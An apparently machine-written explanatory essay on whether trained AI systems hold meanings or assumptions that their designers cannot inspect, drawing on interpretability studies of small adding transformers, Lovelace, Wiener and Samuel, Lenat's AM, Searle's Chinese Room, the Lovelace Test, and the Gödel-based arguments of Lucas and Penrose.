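# Can a system built by humans understand its own axioms and meanings in ways its designers cannot inspect?

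## What designers write and what training produces

The philosophy of artificial intelligence asks whether a machine can understand something its makers cannot inspect. The question has roots in mathematical logic and, more recently, has also been studied in many experiments. Some hold that whoever wrote a system's core algorithms can fully understand any meaning the system constructs, so perhaps nothing it understands is really its own. Others answer that the designers of a learning system wrote only the training procedure (the code, the objective and the data that adjust the system), and that what the system learned is stored in numbers nobody wrote. The dispute covers both the meanings of a system's internal states and its axioms, in the loose sense of whatever it takes for granted.

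### Two ways to make an adding machine

A programmer who wants a computer to add two long numbers can write out the method children learn at school. The program starts with the rightmost column, adds the two digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries a one if the result is ten or more, and moves left. This takes perhaps ten lines, and the programmer can say what each one is for. If sums with long carries come out wrong, the programmer finds the faulty line and rewrites it.

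In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) instead trained 46 small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to add, subtract or do both. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on stored numbers called weights. The researchers chose the symbols, the number of layers (mostly two or three) and the number of attention heads in each layer, which are components that fetch information from other positions in the text. They also chose a formula for scoring wrong answers and a standard routine that adjusts the weights slightly, 64 practice questions at a time, to improve the score. Training took up to an hour. The researchers did not write the resulting weights, about ten million of them, or a rule for carrying.

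The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. Early networks failed on sums such as 55555 + 44446, where a carry runs through every column. No line of code handled carrying, so the researchers had nothing to repair directly. Instead, they enriched 60 percent of the training questions with known hard cases and trained again. In the end, 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions.

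The researchers then had to find out how these networks added. The method they describe works from left to right, unlike the one taught in school. It classifies each column as "carries", "does not carry" or "undecided" (the digits sum to nine, so the column carries only if it receives a carry from the right), and it resolves the undecided columns by combining them with the columns further right. All 27 accurate networks that could add used this basic method, but they differed in which head did which job and in how many heads duplicated each other's work. The most thorough tests covered only four networks. The evidence for the others comes from an automated search and from switching parts off. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that two-layer networks of a different design divide the work differently. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column,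 and the second works out where a carry is due and applies it.

None of this is inherent to the network format, because people can set weights by hand too. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. As of April 2026, the smallest hand-set entry had 10 weights and the smallest trained one had 62, both with perfect scores on the test. Whoever set a weight by hand had a reason for it, just as the author of the school program had a reason for each line. The contest also bars any logic specific to addition from the surrounding code, which has to work unchanged for some other task with other weights, so everything specific to addition is in the weights.

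Commercial models are much larger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral had published a trillion weights. The size of the matching training code is harder to state because most developers who release weights keep their data and training process private, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Public code gives some idea. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* presents 200 lines of Python that train and run a small language model, and he regards everything beyond them as efficiency. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, put Karpathy's complete small chat system, including its web page, at around 8,000 lines. Even if a trillion-weight model needed a million lines, it would have a million weights for each line.

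Missing documents are only part of the difficulty. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes a family of models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, whose makers also released the training data, code, training logs and intermediate versions. Someone could read all of it and still not know what the weights do.

### Terms for the inside of a network

Weights stay fixed while a trained network is in use. Activations are the temporary values the network computes while handling one input. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses that way. A pattern that accompanies a carry in addition but has no effect on the computation would not qualify. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers treat as a unit because it tracks some property of the input. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out all or part of a task.

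A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a property off the activations. It can show that information about the carry is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change an activation or switch off a component and see how the output changes. When Quirke and colleagues swapped in the deciding carry from a different sum, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The network retained 94 percent of its accuracy, or 62 percent under a harsher version of the test. When they kept 48 components picked at random, it retained none. Research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts in this way is called mechanistic interpretability.

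### Axioms, assumptions and understanding

A formal axiom is a sentence that a proof system accepts without proof, such as "x + 0 = x" in arithmetic. People write these axioms down, so anyone can read them. Gödel's theorem, on what such systems cannot prove, concerns axioms of this kind. A working assumption is something a system relies on in its behaviour, whether or not it is written anywhere as a sentence. One of the early networks that Quirke and colleagues trained answered "minus zero" when it subtracted a number from itself, as though equal numbers left a negative remainder. Nobody had put that in. The researchers noticed it from the wrong answers, and for six-digit questions they raised the share of such cases in training from 0.0001 to 0.6 percent. A network has working assumptions whether anyone wants them or not, but it has formal axioms only where it works with a proof system.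 Whether a machine understands its own axioms is therefore two separate questions, one about formal axioms and one about working assumptions.

There is also no settled account of what "understands" requires. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main accounts into two families. Model-based accounts define understanding by a system's internal structure, such as a representation of how the parts of a subject depend on each other, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. The paper compares two imagined programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of measurements and is right on 83 percent of a test. The other computes it from Newton's formula, ignores air resistance, and is right on 76 percent. Someone who equates understanding with the test score must prefer the table. Someone who cares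 about internal structure will prefer the formula. Someone who defines understanding by ability, but counts more than the test score, may also prefer the formula because it gives answers for times that are missing from the table.

Either family of accounts can add further requirements. One is the right causal history, so that a state about strawberries must trace back to strawberries, perhaps through people who labelled pictures of them. Another is subjective experience. An inspector would look at the internals on a model-based account, at behaviour on an ability-based one, and at the training data if history counts. If experience counts, it is unclear where to look, because no measure of it is widely accepted, as Chen and colleagues note.

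### What inspecting a system amounts to

At minimum, inspecting a network means having its weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described how little this may explain. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, it has millions of weights, and its makers still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, even though they have a complete description of it. The paper appeared some years before the work on adding networks, which fit this account much less well. According to *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), the full list of a network's matrices might already be called an algorithm, but a succinct algorithm for the same computation would explain far more.

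Being able to predict the behaviour is a separate achievement, and it does not even require the numbers. Anyone who can add knows what an accurate adding network will print without opening it. Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, expected something similar of learning machines in general. The teacher of such a machine would often be very largely ignorant of what went on inside, he thought, and yet able to some extent to predict what it would do. (Whoever has the weights can also run the network and see. But that gives one answer at a time, and no warning about inputs that nobody has tried.)

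The most demanding grade is being able to say what the states mean, for instance that a particular cluster of activations stands for an undecided carry and that the network uses it that way. A system is opaque when people have all of its code and weights and still cannot do this. Ordinary secrecy is different. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. The program baffled outsiders, but Turing understood it because he had set it up.

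Inspection can fail because it is too much work. A person reading one weight a second would need more than 31,000 years to read a trillion of them. Better tools might shorten the job, so a meaning hidden for this reason is hidden only for now. A stronger claim is that inspection is impossible in principle. Lillicrap and Kording left open whether people might one day understand a trained image network or researchers might prove that nobody can. They also raised the possibility that humans never manage it but a more capable machine does.

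There may also be no fact about what a state means. In the adding networks, outside the units column, the "undecided" state occurs exactly when two digits add up to nine, which is also the only time the carry depends on the column to the right. The state could mean "these digits make nine" or "this depends on the next column", and both readings fit every possible sum. Perhaps the way later parts of the network use the state decides between them. If nothing does, an inspector who cannot choose has not overlooked anything, and it would be odd to say the network has a meaning that its designers cannot see.

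### The designers' argument

The case for saying that designers can see through whatever their system constructs has four steps:

1. The designers know the system's core algorithm.
2. Everything the system constructs follows from that algorithm and its inputs.
3. Whoever knows the premises can see what follows from them.
4. So no meaning is hidden from the designers.

This is close to a description of everyday practice for the school program for addition, but several of its words need defining when it is applied to a trained network. Chen and colleagues distinguish a base system, the general technique before any training, from a trained system with its weights in place. The "core algorithm" of step 1 might therefore be the training code, which the designers wrote, or the computation that the trained network performs. The "inputs" of step 2 have to include all the training data and the random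 values from which training starts. "See", in step 3, could mean calculating the consequences, predicting the behaviour or saying what the states mean, and the conclusion can be no stronger than the sense that step 3 supports.

In its strongest form, step 3 assumes that a mind immediately grasps all the consequences of any fact presented to it. Turing called this assumption a fallacy. A defender may reply that the argument requires only that the designers could work out the consequences. Much of the disagreement is then about what "could" means here, and whether it includes work that would take thousands of years.

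The four steps do not show that the system has no meaning of its own, though some people draw that conclusion. The steps concern who can see a meaning, and the conclusion concerns whose meaning it is. Philosophers call a meaning derived if a thing has it only because someone uses or intends the thing that way, as with ink marks on paper, and original if it does not come from an outside interpreter. If a diary is written in a cipher that nobody alive can break, its marks still have only the meaning that the diarist gave them. And if a brain scanner could one day read all of a woman's thoughts, we would still need a further argument to show that the thoughts were not hers.

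The further conclusion therefore follows from step 4 only with an added premise. One such premise is that a system has a meaning of its own only if its designers cannot see that meaning. Another is that whatever follows from what the designers wrote gets its meaning from them. The second premise makes steps 3 and 4 unnecessary. If it is true, it also applies to a system whose designers cannot read any of its states.

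## The view that a program means only what its makers put into it

The idea that a machine's output gets all its meaning from the people who wrote its instructions is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In her view, it could follow an analysis but could not anticipate truths.

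She did not mean that the Engine could never print anything new. The same note sets out a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that is tedious to calculate, and its purpose was to show that the Engine could produce results no human had worked out first. Elsewhere she imagined the Engine composing elaborate music. What she denied was that any of this would begin with the machine. (Turing, who discussed the remark in 1950, answered that machines often took him by surprise.)

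Lovelace was writing about a machine that follows a list of operations, and her remark does not obviously apply to one that learns. In *The Challenge to the Computer*, an essay that The Great Ideas Online reissued in 2008, the philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished completely programmed computers, which do only what their programs specify, from "robots", his word for machines that people build to simulate learning, problem-solving and discovery. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in Fortune, made no such distinction and held that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its program and data. Because this claim includes the data, it covers learning machines too, but it does not imply that a machine's makers know its conclusions. Euclid, for example, did not know every theorem that follows from his axioms.

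### Wiener and Samuel

Two people who knew the early learning machines had already argued about this in *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, attacked the slogan that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His main example was checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives numerical weights to things like captured pieces and freedom of movement, totals them for each possible move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning machine also keeps a record of past games. It occasionally stops playing, calculates which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and continues with the new weights.

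Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers-playing machines were clearly better at the game than the people who had programmed them. The machines could consider only the factors they had been given, and they were clumsy in the endgame because most of them used one strategy throughout the game. But people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and even in the weights they settled on. Wiener concluded that the designer loses an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its results. He allowed that people could perhaps eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but this might happen long after the machine had finished its task, or many generations later. He compared the danger to the stories of the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which magic does exactly what someone asked for and nobody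 can stop it in time.

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program of this kind. He began it in the early 1950s, and it was soon beating him, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. His reply to Wiener appeared that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says the intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

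Suppose the program gives up a piece to gain freedom of movement. Samuel never intended that sacrifice, and he may not have expected the program to give movement so much weight. But he wanted it to win, he made movement one of the factors, and he wrote the rule that raised the weight. On his account, the program's aim of gaining movement is his own aim of winning, worked out by his rule. The view is strongest here, because a person chose and named every factor the program weighs. A network that learns to add has no named factors, and nobody told it to track the "undecided" column.

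Samuel and Wiener could both be right, because Wiener's claim is about who understands what the machine is doing and Samuel's is about whose purposes it serves. A programmer can lose track of how a program pursues his aims while the aims remain his. Samuel's case is weakest in the choice he offers at the end, where he assumes that human will is not mechanical. If people are mechanical and still have intentions, then a state that a machine derives by fixed rules could also be an intention.

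Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, looked back at a 1952 paper in which Wiener had seen no danger of an independent will in machines, only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel found that paper level-headed, although he thought it underrated computers, and he judged Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. This judgment about the dangers of automation does not address Wiener's claim about what programmers understand.

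### A program said to have rediscovered number theory

In 1976 a new program seemed to settle whether computers can make original discoveries. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, recalled that it looked like a very positive answer. Douglas Lenat's AM, short for Automated Mathematician, started with 115 simple concepts, such as the union of two sets, and no concept of number. Lenat, in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), described 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, which proposed small tasks for the program and gave reasons for each. AM took up whichever task had the highest priority. In one hour, Lenat reported, it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at theorems such as unique factorisation, the fact that every whole number above one is a product of primes in only one way. (AM conjectured these theorems.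 It had no means of proving them.)

AM arrived at numbers after it searched for pairs of equal sets and found very few. According to one of its heuristics, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker test may be more interesting. AM therefore weakened its test for equality and arrived at one that any two lists of the same length pass. It then applied a built-in operation called Canonize, which searches for a way of rewriting lists, F, such that F(x) and F(y) are equal exactly when lists x and y have the same length. Replacing every element with the symbol T meets this condition. A list of three animals and a list of three colours both become a row of three T's, which can serve as the number three. Joining two rows is then addition, and a program that builds a row whose length is the product of two other rows' lengths is multiplication.

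AM contained only short Lisp programs that handled lists, and people interpreted these programs as being about numbers. People also did much of the work of separating AM's worthwhile concepts from the rest. Most of its other concepts were either already well known or worthless, like the operation that tests whether x equals y and then inserts the answer, true or false, into z. Lenat liked the result that any angle up to 180 degrees is within a degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes in degrees are prime numbers (counting 0 and 1 as primes). AM also kept switching from its current task to any new concept that looked interesting, so a user who wanted it to finish the task had to tell it to ignore the new concept.

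Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found the techniques of Lenat's program AM somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance. Their paper, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, opens by describing a habit they saw in the field. A researcher writes a complicated program and adds a theory of how it works, and readers believe the theory because the program exists, even where the two do not match in detail. AM's step to number, for example, depended on Canonize, which Lenat seemed to have written with that step in mind, and on his reading of rows of T's as numbers. If so, the idea of number was in AM's design before the program ran, and Lenat's interpretation made it explicit afterwards.

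Lenat came to accept part of this. He had blamed AM's eventual failure to find anything new on its inability to invent heuristics, so he built a successor, Eurisko, to invent them. This proved much harder than he expected. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown gave a different explanation of AM's success. AM made new concepts by small changes to Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to the mathematics of lists and sets that a small change to a meaningful program often gave another meaningful program. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first elements match and then doing the same with the rest of each list. Without the check on the elements, the program tests only whether both lists run out at the same time, and so whether they have the same length. In other fields, Lenat had to design a language in which small changes would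 again make sense. The experience led Lenat and Brown to ask "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that programs discover.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM. He concluded from Eurisko that a discovery program needs a close fit between the form of its representations and what they mean. Lenat supplied that fit in AM by choosing Lisp, which is good evidence that much of the program's meaning came from its maker. But it does not show that Lenat could see what he had put in, since he wrote every line of AM and still needed seven years and a second program to learn why it worked.

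The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of a related mistake in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers name a part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then treat the name as evidence of what the part does, though the program would run the same under any other name. McDermott suggested calling the part something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmers could still convince anyone that it had to do with understanding. If we do this to AM, the word "number" disappears and the rows of T's remain. They still obey the laws of addition, so they pass at least part of the test. Trained networks start with no names inside, but their makers can make the same mistake later when they label what they find there.

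### The Chinese Room

AM's critics showed where one program's meanings came from, but left open whether a better program could have meanings of its own. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program, whichever program it is, is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Roger Penrose reached a related conclusion from Gödel's theorem.

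The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes whether machines can think at all from whether they can reach or surpass the human level. Searle's argument is about the first question, so better performance does not answer that argument.

Searle argued that the answers seem meaningful because the people who write the program, send in the questions and read the replies understand Chinese. The symbols mean something only to those people, so the symbols' meaning is derived. He held that a person's own thoughts have original meaning (he often said "intrinsic"), which the brain's causal powers produce. Daniel Dennett replied that human meaning is also derived, from natural selection. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) accepts granting computers some intentionality (being about something), because people assemble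 them for the purpose of computing. Searle could agree and add that the purpose belongs to the people who assembled them.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook, left the room and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

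But this assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing that goes on inside him does. Defenders of the systems reply deny this and say the memorised program would be a second system in the same head, with its own answers to questions about its childhood or favourite food. Searle found this absurd. His story is persuasive partly because of its scale. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need tens of thousands of years to work out by hand a single word of a trillion-weight language model's output, and what he noticed along the way would tell us little about the whole process. This weakens the step from "I understand nothing" to "nothing here understands", though it does not show that the whole process understands anything.

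Searle's argument does not depend on who wrote the rules. He could follow rules produced by a training procedure and still not understand the symbols. Some critics of language models take a similar position. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model puts words together according to how they occur in its training text, without reference to meaning, and that the reader supplies the meaning. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case for a general audience in *The AI Con* (2025).

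If that is right, however, the designers may not be the source of the meaning. Whoever wrote Searle's rulebook presumably knew Chinese, but engineers can train a network on Chinese text without knowing the language. The network's answers would get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the answers, and the engineers might not know what the answers were about.

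### The Lovelace Test and black boxes

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), turned Lovelace's remark into a test. They objected that Turing's own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encourages tricks, and that the people who build such machines know it. Their alternative looks at what the machine's architect can explain. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

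1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output comes from processes the machine can repeat and is not a fluke caused by faulty hardware.
3. The architect, or anyone with the architect's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a storytelling program themselves, called Brutus. They could explain its stories from its design, so it failed.

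Trained networks, such as the image networks that Lillicrap and Kording discussed, seem to meet the third condition easily. Bringsjord addressed this objection in a conversation with the engineer Robert Marks, which Mind Matters published in *Thinking Machines?* in 2020. The site belongs to a centre that Marks directs and that defends human exceptionalism. Bringsjord granted that the networks are black boxes, but said they do not pass because people know the function each network is learning, meaning the rule that gives the right output for each input. When a car learns to stay in its lane, nobody can follow how the network arrives at its approximation, but the function is extremely simple. Even in Go, he said, we can define perfect play, and we know that an algorithm for it exists.

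He is right about Go. Perfect play is completely defined if every finished game is valued by its result and every other position by the best value that the player to move can reach, assuming that the opponent does the same. But no computer could finish the calculation. Wiener described the same procedure for checkers, called it an impossible task and pointed out that game-playing machines do not work that way. So AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, computes a different function from the one people can define, and that function depends on its weights.

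People can therefore know the intended function without knowing what the network's states stand for. The adding networks show this more clearly than AlphaGo does, because people can calculate sums as well as define them. Researchers still had to examine the inside of the networks to find the undecided columns, and nothing in the definition of addition suggested that early versions would fail on long carries. Bringsjord could accept all of this, because his concern is whether the machine originates anything. But his answer gives up the claim that designers can explain the output, which was the whole of the third condition. In effect he has added a fourth condition, that nobody can state the function.

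Bringsjord thought a novel "of the right sort" would meet the standard, once he had checked that it contained no stored passages. Flannery O'Connor could make a reader feel what a character feels in a few sentences, and he said "we don't have the algorithm" for that. Marks would have called AlphaGo creative if it had played checkers without further programming, but Bringsjord considered that problem-solving, since Go and checkers have the same formal structure.

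For open-ended writing, such as the stories that language models write, people do not know the function in the sense that Bringsjord's answer needs. Designers do know what they reward. In the first stage of training, they reward giving a high probability to the word that actually comes next in an existing text. But nothing determines the right next word of a story that nobody has written, whereas the rules of Go determine the best move even in positions that nobody has reached. Later in training, developers often reward the answers that human judges prefer, and the judges cannot write down the rule they are applying. Designers can score a piece of writing without being able to state a function that produces good writing.

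Marks can still say that the stories are not good enough. Some may not be, but that is a judgement about prose, and a dull story can be as hard to explain as a good one. It is fair to ask for a check for stored passages, but the check is impractical wherever the training data are private. Marks also argued more broadly that computers, including deep learning systems, do what people train them to do, and that surprising results are not creativity. But people specify less when they train a computer than when they program it. Programmers who tell a machine to carry the one choose the step it takes. People who reward correct sums choose only the result they want, and they do not always get it, as the network that answered "minus zero" shows.

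This leaves the original third condition, in which "cannot explain" might mean "cannot yet" or "never could". If it means "never could", nobody knows whether any network passes. If it means "cannot yet", a language model might pass today and fail once researchers have better tools, even though its weights stay the same.

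## The argument that builders can always see past a machine's axioms

The Lovelace Test leaves open whether people will one day explain a given machine. Some philosophers have used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that builders can always see past the axioms of any machine that reasons from axioms. In their view, anyone who has the machine's full specification can find a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that an outsider can see is true. If they are right, builders can do this even when the machine learned its axioms by itself.

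### What Gödel proved

Peano arithmetic is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. One axiom is that zero does not come directly after any number, and another is that adding the number after y to x gives the number after x + y. Multiplication has similar axioms, and there is also a principle of induction: if zero has some property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can therefore check any proof and, given unlimited time, print every theorem.

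Gödel assigned a code number to each sentence and each proof, so that a claim about what Peano arithmetic can prove becomes a claim about numbers, which Peano arithmetic can itself express. He then constructed a sentence, G, that means "no number is the code of a proof of G". If Peano arithmetic could prove G, some number would be the code of that proof. Peano arithmetic could prove this by calculation, and so prove the negation of G as well. A consistent system cannot prove both, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove G. In that case no number is the code of a proof of G, so G is true.

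This is the first incompleteness theorem. The second gives a more natural example. The consistency statement of Peano arithmetic, Con(PA), states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Con(PA) is true, but the system cannot prove it. If we add Con(PA) as an axiom, the stronger system, PA + Con(PA), proves Con(PA) in one line, but it cannot prove its own consistency statement. If we add that too, we get a third system with the same problem. Koellner (2018) describes another sequence of increasingly strong systems in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms about sets of numbers, proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on without end.

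We can also read Con(PA) as the claim that a certain computer program never halts. The program goes through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. Running a program for long enough will disprove a false claim that it never halts, but no amount of running will confirm a true one, so we need some other reason to believe it.

A consistent system can still be unsound, meaning that it proves something false. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the system we get by adding the negation of G. The new system proves a falsehood about the ordinary numbers, though it correctly describes an unintended structure with extra "numbers" in it.

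The theorems apply to any consistent system that has enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. A system that can add but not multiply is too weak. The adding networks that Quirke and colleagues trained also fall outside the theorems, because there are only finitely many sums of two six-digit numbers and a computer could check them all. The theorems also have no bearing on a working assumption like the one behind the answer "minus zero".

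### Lucas's game against the mechanist

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He argued that a machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so someone with enough time and paper could write the operations down as rules of inference and the assumptions as axioms. The statements the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system, which has a Gödel sentence. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce this sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concluded that the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

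Giving the machine the missing sentence as an axiom, an obvious reply, makes it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Lucas also considered a machine with a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. The routine is one of the machine's rules, and even the system with infinitely many added sentences has a Gödel sentence that is not among them. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, moves first by committing to one definite machine. Lucas wins if he can name one thing that this machine cannot do and a mind can. He admitted that machines are better than people at many other things.

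The argument does not apply to an inconsistent machine, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the two claims when they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This is a fair reason to treat people as basically consistent. But Lucas also has to know that the particular machine he is considering is consistent, and he cannot infer that from how people handle their own contradictions.

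In a 1996 talk, *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) later proposed asking the mechanist whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent and cannot be a model of a mind. If the mechanist says no, the machine must be consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true and a mind can assert it. But a mechanist who has trained the machine can honestly answer "I don't know", because knowing that the machine cannot prove its Gödel sentence requires knowing that it is consistent, and the person who trained it may have no way to find out. Lucas would dismiss this mechanist for failing to vouch for the model, but the model could still be correct.

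Near the end of the 1961 paper, Lucas conceded that a sufficiently complex construction might stop being predictable, even in principle, and "begin to have a mind of its own". He was responding to Turing's comparison of brains to atomic piles, which behave quite differently above a certain size. Such a construction would do things that people recognised as intelligent and that nobody had programmed into it. Lucas would then no longer call it a machine. Its makers would have created a mind, much as parents do, but by "constructing very, very complicated systems of, say, valves and relays".

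A trained network fits only part of this description. Nobody programmed its weights. Lucas thought we must be able to explain a machine as a whole by the workings of its parts, and people cannot yet do this for most networks. But each part does exactly what its numbers determine, and anyone with the weights can calculate the output. Lucas also expected a construction with a mind of its own to answer its own Gödel question correctly, which no consistent program can do by proof. By that standard, a network on a computer is still a machine, however little its makers understand it. Lucas was more generous in 1996, when AI researchers objected that their neural networks were subtler than the machines he had in mind. He did not dispute this, and reminded them that he had allowed for silicon with a mind of its own.

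### Penrose's robots

Lucas's argument works best on a machine whose rules somebody could write out and recognise as rules. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose gave an argument meant to cover also a machine whose finished program nobody could follow. The journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on the book, and his reply to them, Penrose (1996), restates the main points.

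In the book, engineers build robots that learn mathematics. They may use neural networks, simulated environments, random inputs and even natural selection among the robots. In the end the robots are slightly better at mathematics than people are. When they have established a result beyond doubt, they mark it as assured. Penrose considered only assured statements of the never-halting kind. The argument runs as follows:

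1. The finished robots may be unfathomable, but the engineers know the mechanisms, M, that produced them.
2. M is a computation. The engineers can therefore construct a formal system, Q(M), whose theorems are the never-halting statements that robots made by M would mark as assured.
3. Everything the robots mark as assured is true, so Q(M) is sound.
4. The Gödel sentence of Q(M) is therefore true, and Q(M) cannot prove it.
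5. So anyone who knows M can be certain of a truth that the robots can never mark as assured.

This is the designers' argument applied to axioms. M takes the place of the core algorithm, and Q(M) contains what the system arrives at by using M. Penrose accepted from the start that the engineers wrote only the training procedure, because his argument needs nothing more.

Penrose, however, wanted to show that such robots are impossible, so he gave the reasoning to a robot. The robot is excellent at computation and can easily take in M. It supposes that M produced it, trusts its own assured statements, and concludes that the Gödel sentence must be true. The sentence here belongs to a slightly larger system, which includes whatever the robots would be certain of supposing that M made them. But the robot is now certain of something that, by Gödel's theorem, it cannot be certain of. In the dialogue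 Penrose wrote for the book, the robot decides that God must have slipped a divine algorithm into it through the chance elements in its construction, and it goes mad. Penrose concluded that no computation can produce mathematical understanding, in robots or in people.

### Whether the builders know that the theorems are true

Step 1 is reasonable for engineers who keep good records, although M would have to include all the training data. Step 2 is sound in principle. With unlimited time, the engineers could rerun the robots' whole education on a computer and write down each assured statement as it appeared, without needing to understand how the robots think. Chance complicates the rerun, but Penrose argued that random elements play no essential part, and a computer could also work through every possible outcome of a finite series of random choices.

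But Q(M) is fragile because the engineers must include every logical consequence of the assured statements. Suppose the robots even once mark as assured a false statement that some computation never halts. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the computation does halt by following it to the end, so Q(M) contains a contradiction and proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence. Human mathematicians do make such mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports an example from Drew McDermott, one of the nine commentators. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 that nobody refuted until 1890.

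Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors and that the robots could too. He added that his argument needs only a finite set of assured statements, so it would take a kind of conspiracy to prevent every computational procedure from removing the errors. Some procedure does get every case in a finite set right, because a list of the right answers exists. But the engineers would need to know which statements are true to pick out that procedure.

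Step 3 has the same gap even if the robots never make a mistake. By running M, the engineers learn what the robots are certain of, but not whether the robots are right. Koellner gives an example that involves no learning. He adds the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The conjecture is equivalent to a never-halting statement, and the enlarged system is consistent exactly if the conjecture is true. Anyone can read these axioms and write down the system's consistency statement, but nobody can know whether that statement is true without settling the conjecture. If the robots finished their education certain of the Riemann hypothesis, knowing every detail of M would not help the engineers determine whether it is true.

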